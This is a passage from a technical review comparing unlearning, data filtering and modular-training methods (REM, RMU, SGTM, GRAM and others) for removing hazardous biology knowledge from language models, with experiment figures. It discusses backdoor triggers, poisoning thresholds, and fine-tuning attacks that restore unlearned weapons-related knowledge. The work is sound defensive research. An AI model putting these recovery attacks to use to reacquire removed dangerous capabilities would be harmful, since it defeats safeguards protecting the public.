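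All these tests assume that the found examples are a random sample of the corrupted ones and that the list contains no clean examples. Elkan and Noto made the first assumption about labeled examples, and it is just as doubtful here. If the developer found only the obvious cases, the method would have to generalize to less obvious ones.

### Redirecting corruption into spare neurons

Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues argue in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) that successful unlearning depends on the share of corrupted examples found (the "discovery rate") and how much the corrupted examples have in common ("regularity"). Random labeling mistakes have low regularity, so missing one does little damage beyond that example. But images with the same trigger have high regularity, so a few missed ones can teach the model the whole pattern again. A forget set on a single subject is probably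 closer to the trigger images, because its documents share vocabulary and facts.

This creates a dilemma. Removing the corruption damages the model, and repairing the damage requires more training on ordinary data. But that data contains the corrupted examples nobody found. REM uses the data anyway and tries to steer the corruption into a disposable part of the network:

1. **Expand.** Add new neurons with random weights to the trained network.
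2. **Remove.** Apply an unlearning method to the original neurons, using only the found examples, until the network gives their corrupted labels less than 20% of the time.
3. **Repair and redirect.** Train the enlarged network on all the data. Every example passes through all the original neurons and a subset of the new ones. The found examples share one subset, and every other example gets its own random subset. The removal method keeps acting on the original neurons, which encourages the network to store the corruption in the shared subset.
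4. **Drop.** Delete the new neurons.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate for up to ten passes through the data. The result is close to modular training, except that the reserved part is added after the model's original training.

The removal method is negative preference optimization (NPO), a gentler form of gradient ascent. In its original version for language models, the loss for each example is −(2/β)·log σ(−β·log r), where σ is the logistic function, β is a constant, and r is the probability the model now gives the unwanted answer divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. The derivative of this loss with respect to log r is 2r^β/(1 + r^β). With β = 1, it starts at 1, the same as for gradient ascent, and falls to 0.18 once the answer is a tenth as likely as before. Because the derivative shrinks as the model forgets, NPO does less damage to the model's other abilities than gradient ascent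 does.

Schoepf and colleagues corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in each of three ways: random wrong labels, swaps between two classes, and a trigger. They tried ten discovery rates, from 10% to 100%. The table shows averages over all of these. "Healed" is the share of corrupted images that the model now classifies correctly. The last column averages the product of the two scores.

| | Healed | Accuracy on clean test images | Combined score |
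|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81% | 91% | 73% |
| NPO alone | 65% | 88% | 56% |
| Retraining without the found images | 54% | 90% | 49% |
| No unlearning | 35% | 90% | 32% |

REM was the only method that did well across all discovery rates and kinds of corruption. With half of the triggered images found, five passes of REM reduced how often the original neurons gave the attacker's answer on such images from 99% to about 10%, which is chance for ten classes. With half of the random wrong labels found, REM healed 75% to 77% of the corrupted images in three runs. Retraining did worst on the regular corruption, where its performance dropped suddenly once some examples were missing from the list.

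The averages come from networks at half the usual capacity. At full capacity, REM's combined score fell to 60% and retraining's to 40%, because larger networks memorize more of the wrong labels. REM also cannot directly identify a corrupted example that nobody found. Each random subset contains a fifth of the new neurons, so on average only a fifth of an unfound example's subset overlaps with the shared one. A version given the full list of corrupted examples when assigning subsets did somewhat better.

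REM took about 11% as long as the original training. Using it on a large language model would be expensive and would require the full training data. The experiments also had a correct label to restore for each image, whereas a developer who wants to remove a model's knowledge of a pathogen has no equivalent.

### Starting from trusted examples

Another approach needs no list of bad examples. *SAP* (Kodge, Ravikumar and colleagues, 2024) takes a classifier trained on partly mislabeled images and selects the 1,000 training images with the lowest loss. These are probably labeled correctly, because a wrong label usually contradicts what the model learned from similar images.

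The method then records the activations that these trusted images produce at each layer and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions in them. If a direction accounts for a share s of the total variation, SAP multiplies the signal along it by

αs / ((α − 1)s + 1).

At the recommended α of 30,000, a direction that accounts for 1% of the variation keeps 99.7% of its strength, while one that accounts for a millionth keeps only 3%. The correction, which is a single change to the weights, therefore almost eliminates signals that are barely present in the trusted images.

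When 25% of CIFAR-10 labels were wrong at random, SAP raised test accuracy from 79.5% to 85.5%. Training only on the correctly labeled images gave 92.5%, so SAP recovered 46% of the accuracy lost to the wrong labels. It recovered less, 22%, when the errors were systematic and confined to similar classes, such as cats and dogs, where accuracy rose from 86.4% to 87.9%. On Clothing1M, a large set of clothing photographs with natural labeling errors, SAP raised accuracy by about two points.

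Low loss would be a poor way to choose trusted examples for removing dangerous knowledge. A mislabeled photograph stands out because it conflicts with other examples, but a clear laboratory protocol has no such conflict, and a good language model may predict it easily. The developer would have to choose the trusted documents by subject, which brings back the labeling problem.

### Very small and damaged forget sets

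Results from language models are more encouraging for short lists. In *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks*, Pal, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied the unlearning method RMU to Zephyr-7B, using random samples of the usual forget set. A coreset is a small subset that works about as well as the full set. They measured the model's general ability with MMLU, a broad exam benchmark.

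| Share of forget set used | WMDP-Bio accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before unlearning) | 64.7% | 58.5% |
| 5% | 28.0% | 56.7% |
| 10% | 27.6% | 56.7% |
| 100% | 30.5% | 57.5% |

Unlearning with 5% of the forget set removed nearly all the measurable knowledge, leaving accuracy near the 25% expected from guessing. The standard RMU recipe uses only 600 of about 25,000 available articles, so 5% is 30 articles. More elaborate ways of choosing the subset did little better than random selection. The same effect appeared with NPO and in experiments on removing news articles and the text of the Harry Potter books.

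Unlearning from a small subset takes more passes through the data. The usual recipe makes one pass, while a 1% subset needed more than 70. But 70 passes through 1% of the data is the same amount of training as one pass through 70% of it. Unlearning evidently requires a certain amount of training on the forget data, but very few documents can supply it.

Unlearning also works with damaged documents. Wang and colleagues altered the forget texts before running RMU on the same model. Unlearning with clean text cut WMDP accuracy from 64% to 32%. Accuracy fell to 34% when 30% of the tokens were masked at random, and to 31% when a language model rewrote the text. Masking more than 30% made unlearning noticeably weaker. A strong watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in generated text) did too, because it garbled the sentences, and accuracy fell only to 38%.

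These results cover noise inside documents that belong on the list, but not harmless documents that a labeler lists by mistake. RMU would train the model to scramble its representations of those harmless documents, and the retain loss would counteract this only where the retain set contained similar text.

### Removing knowledge or scrambling a topic?

Unlearning worked with 30 articles, while retraining failed even with 80% of the poison found, partly because the two methods use different retain sets. In the image experiments, the retain set is everything the developer did not identify as poison, including the corrupted examples they missed. RMU's retain set is usually a separate collection, often of general text, so the model never trains on the missed documents again and cannot relearn the subject from them. What it learned from them the first time may still be in its weights.

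The other reason is that RMU depends on recognizing the subject, and a few articles may contain enough of its vocabulary for that. Pal and colleagues had a language model pick out the keywords in a small forget set, then ran RMU on the keywords alone. With 300 passes, this produced most of the effect. Wang and colleagues got about the same result from the important words as from the full documents. A list of terms such as "anthrax" and "Ebola" contains hardly any facts, so RMU can't be erasing facts one at a time.

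The unlearned models' output supports the same conclusion. When given the start of a passage on using viruses to deliver vaccines, the models produced strings of symbols and fragments. A model that had never been trained on the subject would be more likely to write a fluent sentence with mistakes, as Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model did about bone cysts. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes existing methods of this type for disturbing activations without regard to which features they represent, even though dangerous and harmless knowledge overlap.

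Coarse suppression still has an advantage when the list is incomplete, because it covers unlisted documents. Li, Pan and colleagues presented this as a strength of their method over earlier ones. The loss of general ability was also small in these tests, though an average over all of MMLU could hide a larger loss in virology.

The benchmark may make unlearning from an incomplete list too easy. Pal and colleagues suspect that its forget documents are highly redundant, and expect a much weaker effect if the documents were independent of one another. Unlearning with small forget sets also seemed easier to undo. When the researchers fine-tuned models unlearned with NPO on unrelated math problems, those unlearned with small forget sets sometimes recovered the lost knowledge faster and more completely.

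### Restoring some facts with others

If unlearning only hides a model's knowledge, an attacker may be able to recover all of it by retraining the model on a part. Deeb and Roger (2024) built a test on this idea in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*. The test requires facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the year the World Health Organization was founded and the year an unrelated treaty was signed.

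They divided such facts into five groups of 157 and unlearned all five. To simulate an attacker, they then retrained the model on four groups (628 facts) and tested it on the fifth. Retraining on the four groups could not teach the model the facts in the fifth, so any recovery had to come from information still in the weights. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on that group after the same retraining.

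The main tests used Llama 3 8B and three sets of facts from its pretraining: dates, exam questions, and WMDP questions with overlapping ones removed. The unlearning methods were RMU, gradient ascent combined with ordinary training on retain data, and training on wrong answers. For every method, the recovery rate was at least 88% when unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on retained subjects by no more than 5%.

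That figure includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 65% on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of 57%, or about 80% of the original score above chance. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. Stronger unlearning did not help much. On the dates, retraining still restored much of the forgotten material even when RMU was strong enough to lower accuracy on retained subjects to 25%.

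Results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned the model on the birthdays of invented people and then unlearned them. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for the other two methods. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model superficially and is therefore easier to reverse. The common tests that teach a model something and then remove it may therefore overstate how thoroughly unlearning works. As a check on the method, they also retrained a model that had not previously seen any of the birthdays. It scored at most 31% after retraining on the four groups, so learning some of the birthdays helped little in predicting the others.

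The test can show that information remains, but passing it doesn't prove that the information is gone. A method might hide each fact in a different place, so that restoring some would not restore others. The test also doesn't suit skills such as programming, which cannot easily be divided into independent pieces.

Deeb and Roger found that RMU did better than gradient ascent when the forget text covered related material but not necessarily the tested facts, which suggests that RMU's effect spreads further beyond the listed text. But this effect is a general tendency to scramble material on a subject, and an attacker who also has only a partial list can reverse it.

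### Blocking facts the defender never had

In *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) try to stop an attacker from teaching a released model new material in a forbidden subject. The defender has some examples from the subject, and the attacker may have different ones.

The method uses a property of the small switches, or gates, inside many language models. Each gate applies a function called SiLU to its input u. When u is strongly negative, the function is almost flat. The gradient that reaches the gate's weights is proportional to the slope at u, so training can barely change them. The slope is 0.5 at u = 0 but only about −0.0004 at u = −10. Gradient sealing pushes selected gates into this flat region in three stages:

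1. Fine-tune a temporary copy of the model on the defender's examples and record which gates' inputs rise.
2. Select the gates with the largest rises, and discard the copy.
3. Train the original model so that the forbidden examples drive the selected gates' inputs below a negative threshold τ. The added loss for each gate is max(0, u − τ)². Two further losses suppress forbidden answers and preserve ordinary ability.

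The method can only work against unseen examples if they use many of the same gates as the defender's examples. When the parts of a 2-billion-parameter model were ranked by how much they changed, the rankings for the defender's examples and for different examples had a correlation of 0.62. Blocking updates to the top 10% of those parts reduced what the model learned from the attacker's examples by 24%. The overlap is useful but far from complete.

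The first test removed WMDP knowledge that the model already had, and the defender and attacker used separate documents. After 125 attack steps, accuracy on the biology questions was 34.1% with gradient sealing and 65.4% with no defense. Ordinary RMU did about as well, at 34.8%, even though Deeb and Roger had recovered most of the knowledge from RMU models. Their attack used the question format and the best of six learning rates. The attack in this test used plain documents at one fixed rate and was probably too weak to show which method had removed more knowledge.

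The second test used invented authors, so the model had no prior information about them. The defender had ten question-answer pairs about each of 20 authors. In one version, the attacker trained the model on the same 200 pairs, and in the other, on 200 different pairs about the same authors. The table shows extraction strength, a measure of how much of the answers the model can reproduce word for word, after five passes of the attack.

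| Model | No defense | Sealed, attacker has different facts | Sealed, attacker has the same facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.3% | 12.4% | 8.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.4% | 19.9% | 9.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 6.7% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 26.4% | 21.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 90.9% | 92.9% | 45.1% |

Gradient sealing cut the score by about half or more on every model when the attacker used the defender's own examples. When the attacker used different facts about the same people, the reduction ranged from a third to nothing. Sealing still ranked first or second among the defenses in nearly every comparison. But on Qwen3.5-9B, the model that learned most from the attack, none of the defenses tested protected against facts missing from the defender's list.

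## Does modular training need fewer labels than filtering?

Unlike REM, gradient routing reserves the disposable part of the network before training starts, so the unwanted material collects there as the model learns it. The method still uses labels to choose which examples go to the reserved part. Whether it needs fewer labels than filtering depends on what the model does with unlabeled forget examples.

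### Changing the backward pass

A network computes its prediction and loss in a forward pass, from the first layer to the last. It then computes its gradients in a backward pass, which runs the other way. Let v be the output of one neuron and D(v) the derivative of the loss L with respect to v. In ordinary training, D(v) is a sum over every later quantity u that the network computes directly from v. Cloud and colleagues multiply each term in the sum by a weight α:

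D(v) = Σ α(v, u) · D(u) · ∂u/∂v, starting from D(L) = 1.

The weights can differ between training examples. If every α is 1, this is ordinary training. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that path, so the example cannot change any parameter that affects the loss only through that path. A negative α reverses the gradient and trains those parameters in the opposite direction. The forward pass stays the same, so the whole network still contributes to every prediction.

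In PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks, the method takes three lines:

```
for layer, mask in zip(layers, masks):
    out = layer(x)
    x = mask * out + (1 - mask) * out.detach()
```

`detach()` returns the same numbers but makes the software treat them as constants in the backward pass. The two terms in the last line therefore always add up to `out`, but the gradient passes only through the first term, where it is multiplied by `mask`.

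### Stories about trees

Cloud and colleagues tested the idea with a procedure called Expand, Route, Ablate (ERA). They used a 28-million-parameter model and 400,000 children's stories written by a language model. The forget set, 20% of the data, was every story that mentioned a tree, forest or woodland.

They added 64 neurons to each of the model's first five layers and trained it from scratch on all the stories. Tokens in labeled forget stories updated the new neurons normally, but updated the original neurons in those layers with a weight between 1 and −0.75. The more typical a token was of forget stories, the lower its weight. "Tree", which never appears in retain stories, got −0.75. "Bird", which is about four times as common in forget stories as in retain stories, got about 0.27, and "fish" got 1. After training, they deleted the new neurons and fine-tuned the model on 64 retain stories,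 usually for one or two steps, to repair the damage.

The negative weights make ERA partly a form of gradient ascent. The original neurons learn to make "tree" less likely, and the new ones have to compensate. Deleting the new neurons could therefore raise the loss on a few suppressed words without removing anything else. Preliminary measurements suggest this is not the main effect. Compared with a model trained only on retain stories, ERA models did worse on unrouted forget-story tokens and better on routed ones.

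To imitate partial labeling, Cloud and colleagues hid the labels of some forget stories and treated those stories as retain stories. They measured how much each method raised the loss on forget stories, and how much of the increase survived fine-tuning on 64 of them. With complete labels, RMU raised the loss most, but fine-tuning undid most of its effect, and the increase from filtering survived best. Whenever some labels were missing, ERA beat RMU and filtering on both measures. DEMix, an older method that also deletes part of a network, worked only with complete labels. Deleting the extra neurons from a control model trained without routing barely changed it, so the routing was responsible for ERA's effect.

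ERA also made the model worse at retain stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed. Given an opening line about a big oak tree, a model trained only on retain stories wrote a fluent story in which the tree is called Bob and goes shopping for thread, while an ERA model wrote "So one day it got a yummy." The ERA model also produced some broken sentences in a story about a girl named Lily, which had nothing to do with trees. Part of the rise in forget loss may therefore come from general damage to the model. When Cloud and colleagues corrected for this in the fully labeled case, ERA resisted fine-tuning only as well as RMU did.

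In *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, Nardo (2025) defends routing by arguing that when mislabeled text repeats facts already stored in the reserved part of a model, the model can use those stored facts and does not have to store them again elsewhere. In a reply, the forum user Sanderson objected that leading AI companies would probably choose between routing and filtering according to how much they care about performance, where routing does worse.

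### Masking parameters instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues reduced this drawback with a variant called Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM), published in December 2025. It applies to transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and a feed-forward layer of neurons, which processes each token separately. SGTM reserves a few heads and neurons in every block for the forget set.

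ERA masks the gradients of neurons' outputs. This also changes the gradients of everything before those neurons, including parameters that the example is supposed to update. The weights that carry a neuron's output onward come after the mask, so forget examples still update them. SGTM instead computes all gradients normally, then sets the gradients of the non-reserved parameters to zero for labeled forget examples before the update.

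| Training data | Forward pass | Backward pass | Updates reserved parameters? | Updates the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled forget | Whole network | Gradients of the rest set to zero | Yes | No |
| Unlabeled | Whole network | Ordinary | Yes | Yes |
| Labeled retain | Reserved parameters set to zero | Ordinary | No | Yes |

The step in the last row trains the rest of the network to work without the reserved parameters, so deleting them later does less damage. For this step, SGTM needs labels for documents that are definitely harmless, which filtering doesn't need. These labels should be fairly easy to get, since most text has no plausible connection to weapons and the method needs only a sample. Shilov and colleagues labeled a quarter of the retain data in one experiment and a tenth in another.

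### Removing Spanish with missing labels

The first test was the bilingual story experiment described earlier, with a 64-million-parameter model and Spanish as the forget set. The corpus has 466 million tokens of English and 718 million of Spanish. Shilov and colleagues reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each block. They varied the share of Spanish stories moved into the unlabeled data from 0% to 100%.

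Deleting part of a network can make it assign extremely low probabilities to some words, which raises the loss without removing much knowledge. To correct for this, one adjustment per vocabulary token was fitted after training, using text in both languages. The filtered models were adjusted in the same way.

SGTM is meant to approximate filtering with complete labels. At every level of incomplete labeling tested, it had a higher loss on Spanish than filtering did. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabeled, SGTM's final loss on Spanish almost matched that of a perfect filter. The loss changed little until more than 20% was unlabeled, and then fell more slowly than with filtering. SGTM also beat the original form of gradient routing on both languages at every level.

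With 1% of the Spanish unlabeled, the SGTM model was worse at English than the filtered model. It finished training with about the same English loss as the filtered model had reached after 80% of its training. A generally weaker model would also be worse at Spanish, so Shilov and colleagues compared checkpoints from throughout training. At any given English loss, the SGTM model was worse at Spanish than the filtered model, so general weakness does not explain the result.

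### How much do unlabeled examples teach?

Shilov and colleagues use a measure called leakage to estimate how much Spanish got into the parameters that the developer keeps, because loss alone doesn't show this. They train ordinary models on all the English stories plus increasing amounts of Spanish, and record each model's Spanish loss. They then find the amount of Spanish that would give an ordinary model the same loss as a given SGTM model. Leakage is that amount divided by the amount of unlabeled Spanish that the SGTM model was trained on.

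When 20% of the Spanish was unlabeled, the SGTM model saw 144 million unlabeled Spanish tokens. After deletion, its loss matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was

965,000 / 144,000,000 = 0.0067, or about 0.7%.

A filtered model learns from every forget token the filter misses, so its leakage is always 100%. SGTM achieved this result with a recall of 80%, but a filter would need a recall of 99.87% to match it, missing only 965,000 of the 718 million Spanish tokens.

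Leakage in the 64-million-parameter model stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unlabeled. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters, even though the reserved part stayed the same size and so made up a shrinking share of the network. If this trend continued, larger models would tolerate worse labels, the opposite of what Shilov and colleagues expect for filters. But the largest of these models is thousands of times smaller than a frontier model.

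Low leakage can still add up over a large corpus. A classifier with 98% recall would miss about 47,000 forget documents in Essential-Web, according to the earlier estimate. At a leakage of 0.7%, a model would learn as much from those as from about 330 documents in ordinary training. Souly and colleagues needed 250 documents to plant a backdoor, although teaching a body of knowledge probably takes more.

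The leakage figures may also be too low. To simplify the comparison between model sizes, Shilov and colleagues left out the correction for extremely low probabilities, so some of the measured loss may come from the deletion itself. Spanish is also an unusually easy forget set because many of its words never appear in English stories, whereas virology and ordinary biology share most of their vocabulary.

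### False positives as well as false negatives

Real classifiers also flag harmless text. In another set of runs on the same stories, Shilov and colleagues varied both recall and the false positive rate and compared SGTM with filtering at each combination. Filtering discards the harmless text that a classifier flags, and SGTM uses it to train parameters that the developer later deletes, so both methods waste it.

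Filtering matched SGTM at removing Spanish only when recall was perfect. SGTM's advantage was largest at a recall of 40% to 80%. SGTM was worse than filtering at English over most of the range, and the gap was largest with classifiers that had high recall and few false positives. SGTM is therefore least useful to a developer who has such a classifier.

In all these runs, every story labeled as retain data was English, and the missed Spanish stories went into the unlabeled data. The experiment therefore doesn't measure the damage from a classifier that confidently labels forget documents as retain data, which is the worse error for SGTM.

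### Removing biology from Wikipedia

The Wikipedia experiment has more natural label errors. Shilov and colleagues used Wikipedia's own topic classifier and gave each article only its highest-scoring topic. An article on a drug or a nature reserve might therefore be labeled medicine or geography even if it contained a good deal of biology. Articles labeled biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. A random tenth of the other articles served as labeled retain data, which probably included some biology.

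The experiment used 254-million-parameter models, again with one attention head and 64 neurons reserved per block. The table adds SGTM to the earlier comparison of a weak filter, which removes biology, and a strict one, which also removes medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The figures are compute ratios.

| | Biology | Neighboring subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGTM | 1% | 62% | about 95% |
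| Weak filter | 5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4% | 33% | 115% |

SGTM removed the most biology knowledge, with a compute penalty of 38% on neighboring subjects and about 5% on general knowledge. It kept much more ability in neighboring subjects than the strict filter did, because it could still train on articles about those subjects. The weak filter was better than SGTM at everything the developer wanted to keep, partly because filtering frees training steps for other subjects.

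Whether SGTM is the better choice therefore depends on how much compute the developer has. The SGTM model knew less biology than either filtered model at any given level of ability in either retained area, so a developer with spare compute can train for longer to get that advantage without giving up retained ability. With a fixed compute budget, SGTM cuts the biology ratio from 5% to 1% but produces a weaker model. Shilov and colleagues acknowledge that filtering might look good enough here, since all three methods removed at least 95% by this measure, but they expect filtering to do worse on frontier models.

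The 1% is also less certain than the other figures. To convert losses into compute, the team fitted a curve to four unfiltered models of different sizes. The smallest used about 1.8% as much compute as the largest, so the SGTM result is extrapolated from the curve to below the smallest model.

Two checks support the general finding. SGTM raised the loss across many biology tokens instead of making a few extremely hard to predict. The trade-offs also looked much the same in a repeat of the experiment that used articles on the military and warfare as the forget set.

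The position of the mask also made a large difference in this experiment. Original gradient routing finished training with about the same losses that the weak filter had reached after 20% of its training. Two versions of SGTM that let forget examples update some of the shared weights kept more general ability than full SGTM, but had a worse trade-off than either filter.

### How long does it take to relearn the biology?

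Shilov and colleagues also ran an adversarial fine-tuning test, training every parameter on an equal mix of biology and other articles. They counted the steps until each model predicted biology as well as the unfiltered model did. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| | Steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |
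| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |

The corpus contains about 137 million tokens of biology. An attacker needed the equivalent of two-thirds of that amount to restore the SGTM model's biology knowledge, and less than a tenth to restore the RMU model's. RMU hides knowledge that the model still has, as Deeb and Roger's tests also suggest. The SGTM model was about as hard to restore as one that had never trained on articles classed as biology.

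SGTM's resistance might come partly from its weaker general ability, which would slow any further learning. To test this, the researchers repeated the attack on filtered models whose training they had stopped early, when their general-knowledge loss matched the SGTM model's. In this comparison, SGTM needed about as many steps as the weak filter. Its biology loss fell faster than the weak filter's at first, before the two curves met. Shilov and colleagues take the faster initial drop to mean that SGTM removed some of the biology only superficially.

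### One training run, two models

In the Wikipedia experiment, the SGTM model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute penalty of 85%. A developer might keep this complete model for vetted users. Labeled biology articles could update only one attention head and 64 neurons per block, which is too little capacity to learn the subject well.

Shilov and colleagues got a better complete model by reserving 256 neurons and letting biology articles update some of the shared weights. This cut the biology penalty before deletion to 30%, with almost no loss on other subjects. After deletion the penalty was 88%, compared with 99% for standard SGTM and 95% for the weak filter. A developer who wants a useful complete model therefore has to accept less thorough removal of biology knowledge.

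### Separate modules for separate subjects

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) makes the complete model a central aim. Its method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every feed-forward layer. Anthropic, which worked on the project with AE Studio, presents it as a way to get the benefits of many separately filtered models while training only one. With four modules, a developer can switch subjects on and off in 16 combinations.

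The output of a GRAM layer is

h_out = Σ mᵢ · Eᵢ(h_in),

where E₁ is the large core module, which is always on, the other Eᵢ are the subject modules, and each mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The label of a training batch determines which modules are on and which parameters the batch updates:

- A batch labeled virology passes through the core and the virology module. It always updates the virology module, and it updates the core and other shared parameters with a set probability, called the auxiliary spread.
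- A batch labeled as general text updates the core and other shared parameters. Some of the time, a randomly chosen subject module is also on and learns from the batch, so that the core works well with or without a module.
- An unlabeled batch passes through every module and updates all of them.

The auxiliary spread sets how strictly the method separates subjects. In tests on children's stories, raising it from 0 to 1 improved the compute ratio on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, but also raised the ratio on deleted topics from 0.69 to 0.89. The main experiment on dual-use subjects used a spread of 0.5, so half of the labeled virology batches also updated the core, which standard SGTM never allows.

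### Results with complete labels

When every label is correct, GRAM does about as well as filtering. Roland and colleagues trained 26-million-parameter models on two million stories sorted into 48 topics, four of which were candidates for forgetting. They compared GRAM with several other methods, including LoRA branches and MaxEnt. With LoRA branches, a developer trains a model on general text only, freezes it, and then trains a small removable add-on for each sensitive subject. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that makes a trained model's predictions on the forget set as uncertain as possible.

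| | General stories | Topics switched on | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA branches | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The figures are compute ratios, and the differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error. The filtering figures required five separate training runs, because filtering requires a new model for each combination of topics.

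The compute ratios for removed topics are much higher than the 1% to 5% for biology in the Wikipedia experiment because most of what a model needs to predict a story about aliens is ordinary English, which it can learn from stories on other topics. Even the filtered models, which never saw the removed topics, scored 0.78. The ratios are therefore useful for comparing methods within this experiment, but not for comparing this experiment with others.

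Roland and colleagues then trained 800-million-parameter models on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens each of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp code, which stood in for a company's private code. Each of these sensitive subjects made up 0.25% of the training data, a more realistic share than the 3.7% in the Wikipedia experiment. GRAM and LoRA branches came close to matching filtering's results on general text, retained subjects and removed subjects. They also resisted fine-tuning on about half a million tokens of the removed material much better than MaxEnt did.

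The same pattern held in fully labeled runs from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects. In a blog post about the work, Roland and colleagues add that the larger models were still better at those subjects in absolute terms.

### Results with half the labels

To test partial labeling, Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the training data, including general text. This test used 400-million-parameter models, half the size of those in the main dual-use experiment. Filtering and LoRA branches treated all the unlabeled data as general text, while GRAM updated every module on it. The table shows compute ratios with all four sensitive subjects removed.

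| | General text | Removed subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA branches | not stated | 0.85 |

Methods that had performed about equally with complete labels performed differently when labels were missing. LoRA branches worsened the most relative to GRAM. In a fully labeled comparison at 200 million parameters, with one run per method, they had a ratio of 0.61 on removed subjects, against 0.69 for GRAM. But with half the labels missing, the general model underneath the add-ons trains on the unlabeled half of the virology papers, and removing the virology add-on cannot remove what the general model learned from them. The filtered model also learns from these papers. In GRAM, what the model learned from unlabeled papers apparently collected mostly in the modules, though Roland and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation directly.

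GRAM's lower ratio came with a three-point drop on general text compared with filtering. GRAM still scored higher on general text than a filter with complete labels, which scored 0.92. Roland and colleagues think the half-labeled models did better than that filter because they learned something from the specialist material that was useful for general text.

These results required a redesign of GRAM. In the main experiment, each subject module was 10% of the size of the ordinary feed-forward layer. In the half-labeled test, each was 1.25%, and the core was slightly smaller than usual. The modules probably had to shrink because unlabeled general text trains all of them, so large modules would absorb general knowledge that is lost when the developer deletes them. Developers would probably have to adjust the module size to how much of their data is labeled, and a frontier training run is too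 expensive to repeat just to find the right size.

The test has the same main weakness as the Spanish one. Roland and colleagues chose which half to leave unlabeled without regard to content, and every remaining label was correct. This is the favorable case Elkan and Noto assumed. The virology module therefore had about 10 million labeled tokens covering every kind of virology paper in the data. If a labeler had overlooked all the papers on one family of viruses, the module would have had no labeled examples of that family. The blog post lists non-random label errors as an open question.

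All these results are also measured in loss. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small to give meaningful scores on tests such as WMDP, and Roland and colleagues reported no test scores. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, tested their filtered models on weapons-related knowledge. Nobody has yet shown how a modular model would do on such tests after the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. Roland and colleagues note that this training could strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic had not used GRAM in its production models when the work appeared in July 2026.

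## Can a model's internal concepts be supervised with few or faulty labels?

Concept supervision needs more detailed labels than modular training because it ties each unit to its own named concept. The clearest experiments with faulty concept labels use image classifiers. Language models with thousands of named units appeared only in 2026.

### From input to concepts to answer

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several ways to train a concept bottleneck model, in which a network g predicts concept values from an input x and a function f predicts the answer y from those values alone. Joint training minimizes

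Σᵢ [ L_Y(f(g(xᵢ)), yᵢ) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(gⱼ(xᵢ), cᵢⱼ) ],

where cᵢⱼ is the label for concept j on example i, L_Y and L_C measure the errors in the answer and the concepts, and λ sets how much the concept labels count. If λ is small, the network can use the concept units for whatever helps it predict the answer. Independent training avoids this by fitting f directly to the concept labels and training g separately.

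One of their datasets, CUB, has 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species and 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing color. The joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

The attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were marked as having black wings, all crows counted as having black wings. This removes random errors but also erases real differences between birds of one species. It works because the species labels are reliable. A pretraining corpus rarely has a second, cleaner set of labels for grouping examples before the vote.

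### How one bad concept spoils a correction

Suppose a model must distinguish two equally common species, A and B. Every A has red wings and no B does. Long tails occur in 60% of A and 40% of B. With correct labels, the model learns to identify the species from wing color alone.

Now suppose labelers get wing color wrong at random on 40% of the photographs. In the labels, 60% of A and 40% of B have red wings, so wing color looks no more informative than tail length. Under independent training, f gives the two concepts equal weight.

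The model then misclassifies the wings of a short-tailed A as not red. The odds of A are (0.4/0.6) × (0.4/0.6), which is a probability of 31%. When a person corrects the wing color, the probability rises to only 50%, because f still gives wing color the wrong weight. With correct labels, the same correction would have raised it to 100%.

### Flipping concept labels on purpose

Park, Mun and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, flipped each concept label with a fixed probability on CUB and on AwA2, a dataset of animal photographs. The fourth column shows accuracy after someone corrects every concept by hand.

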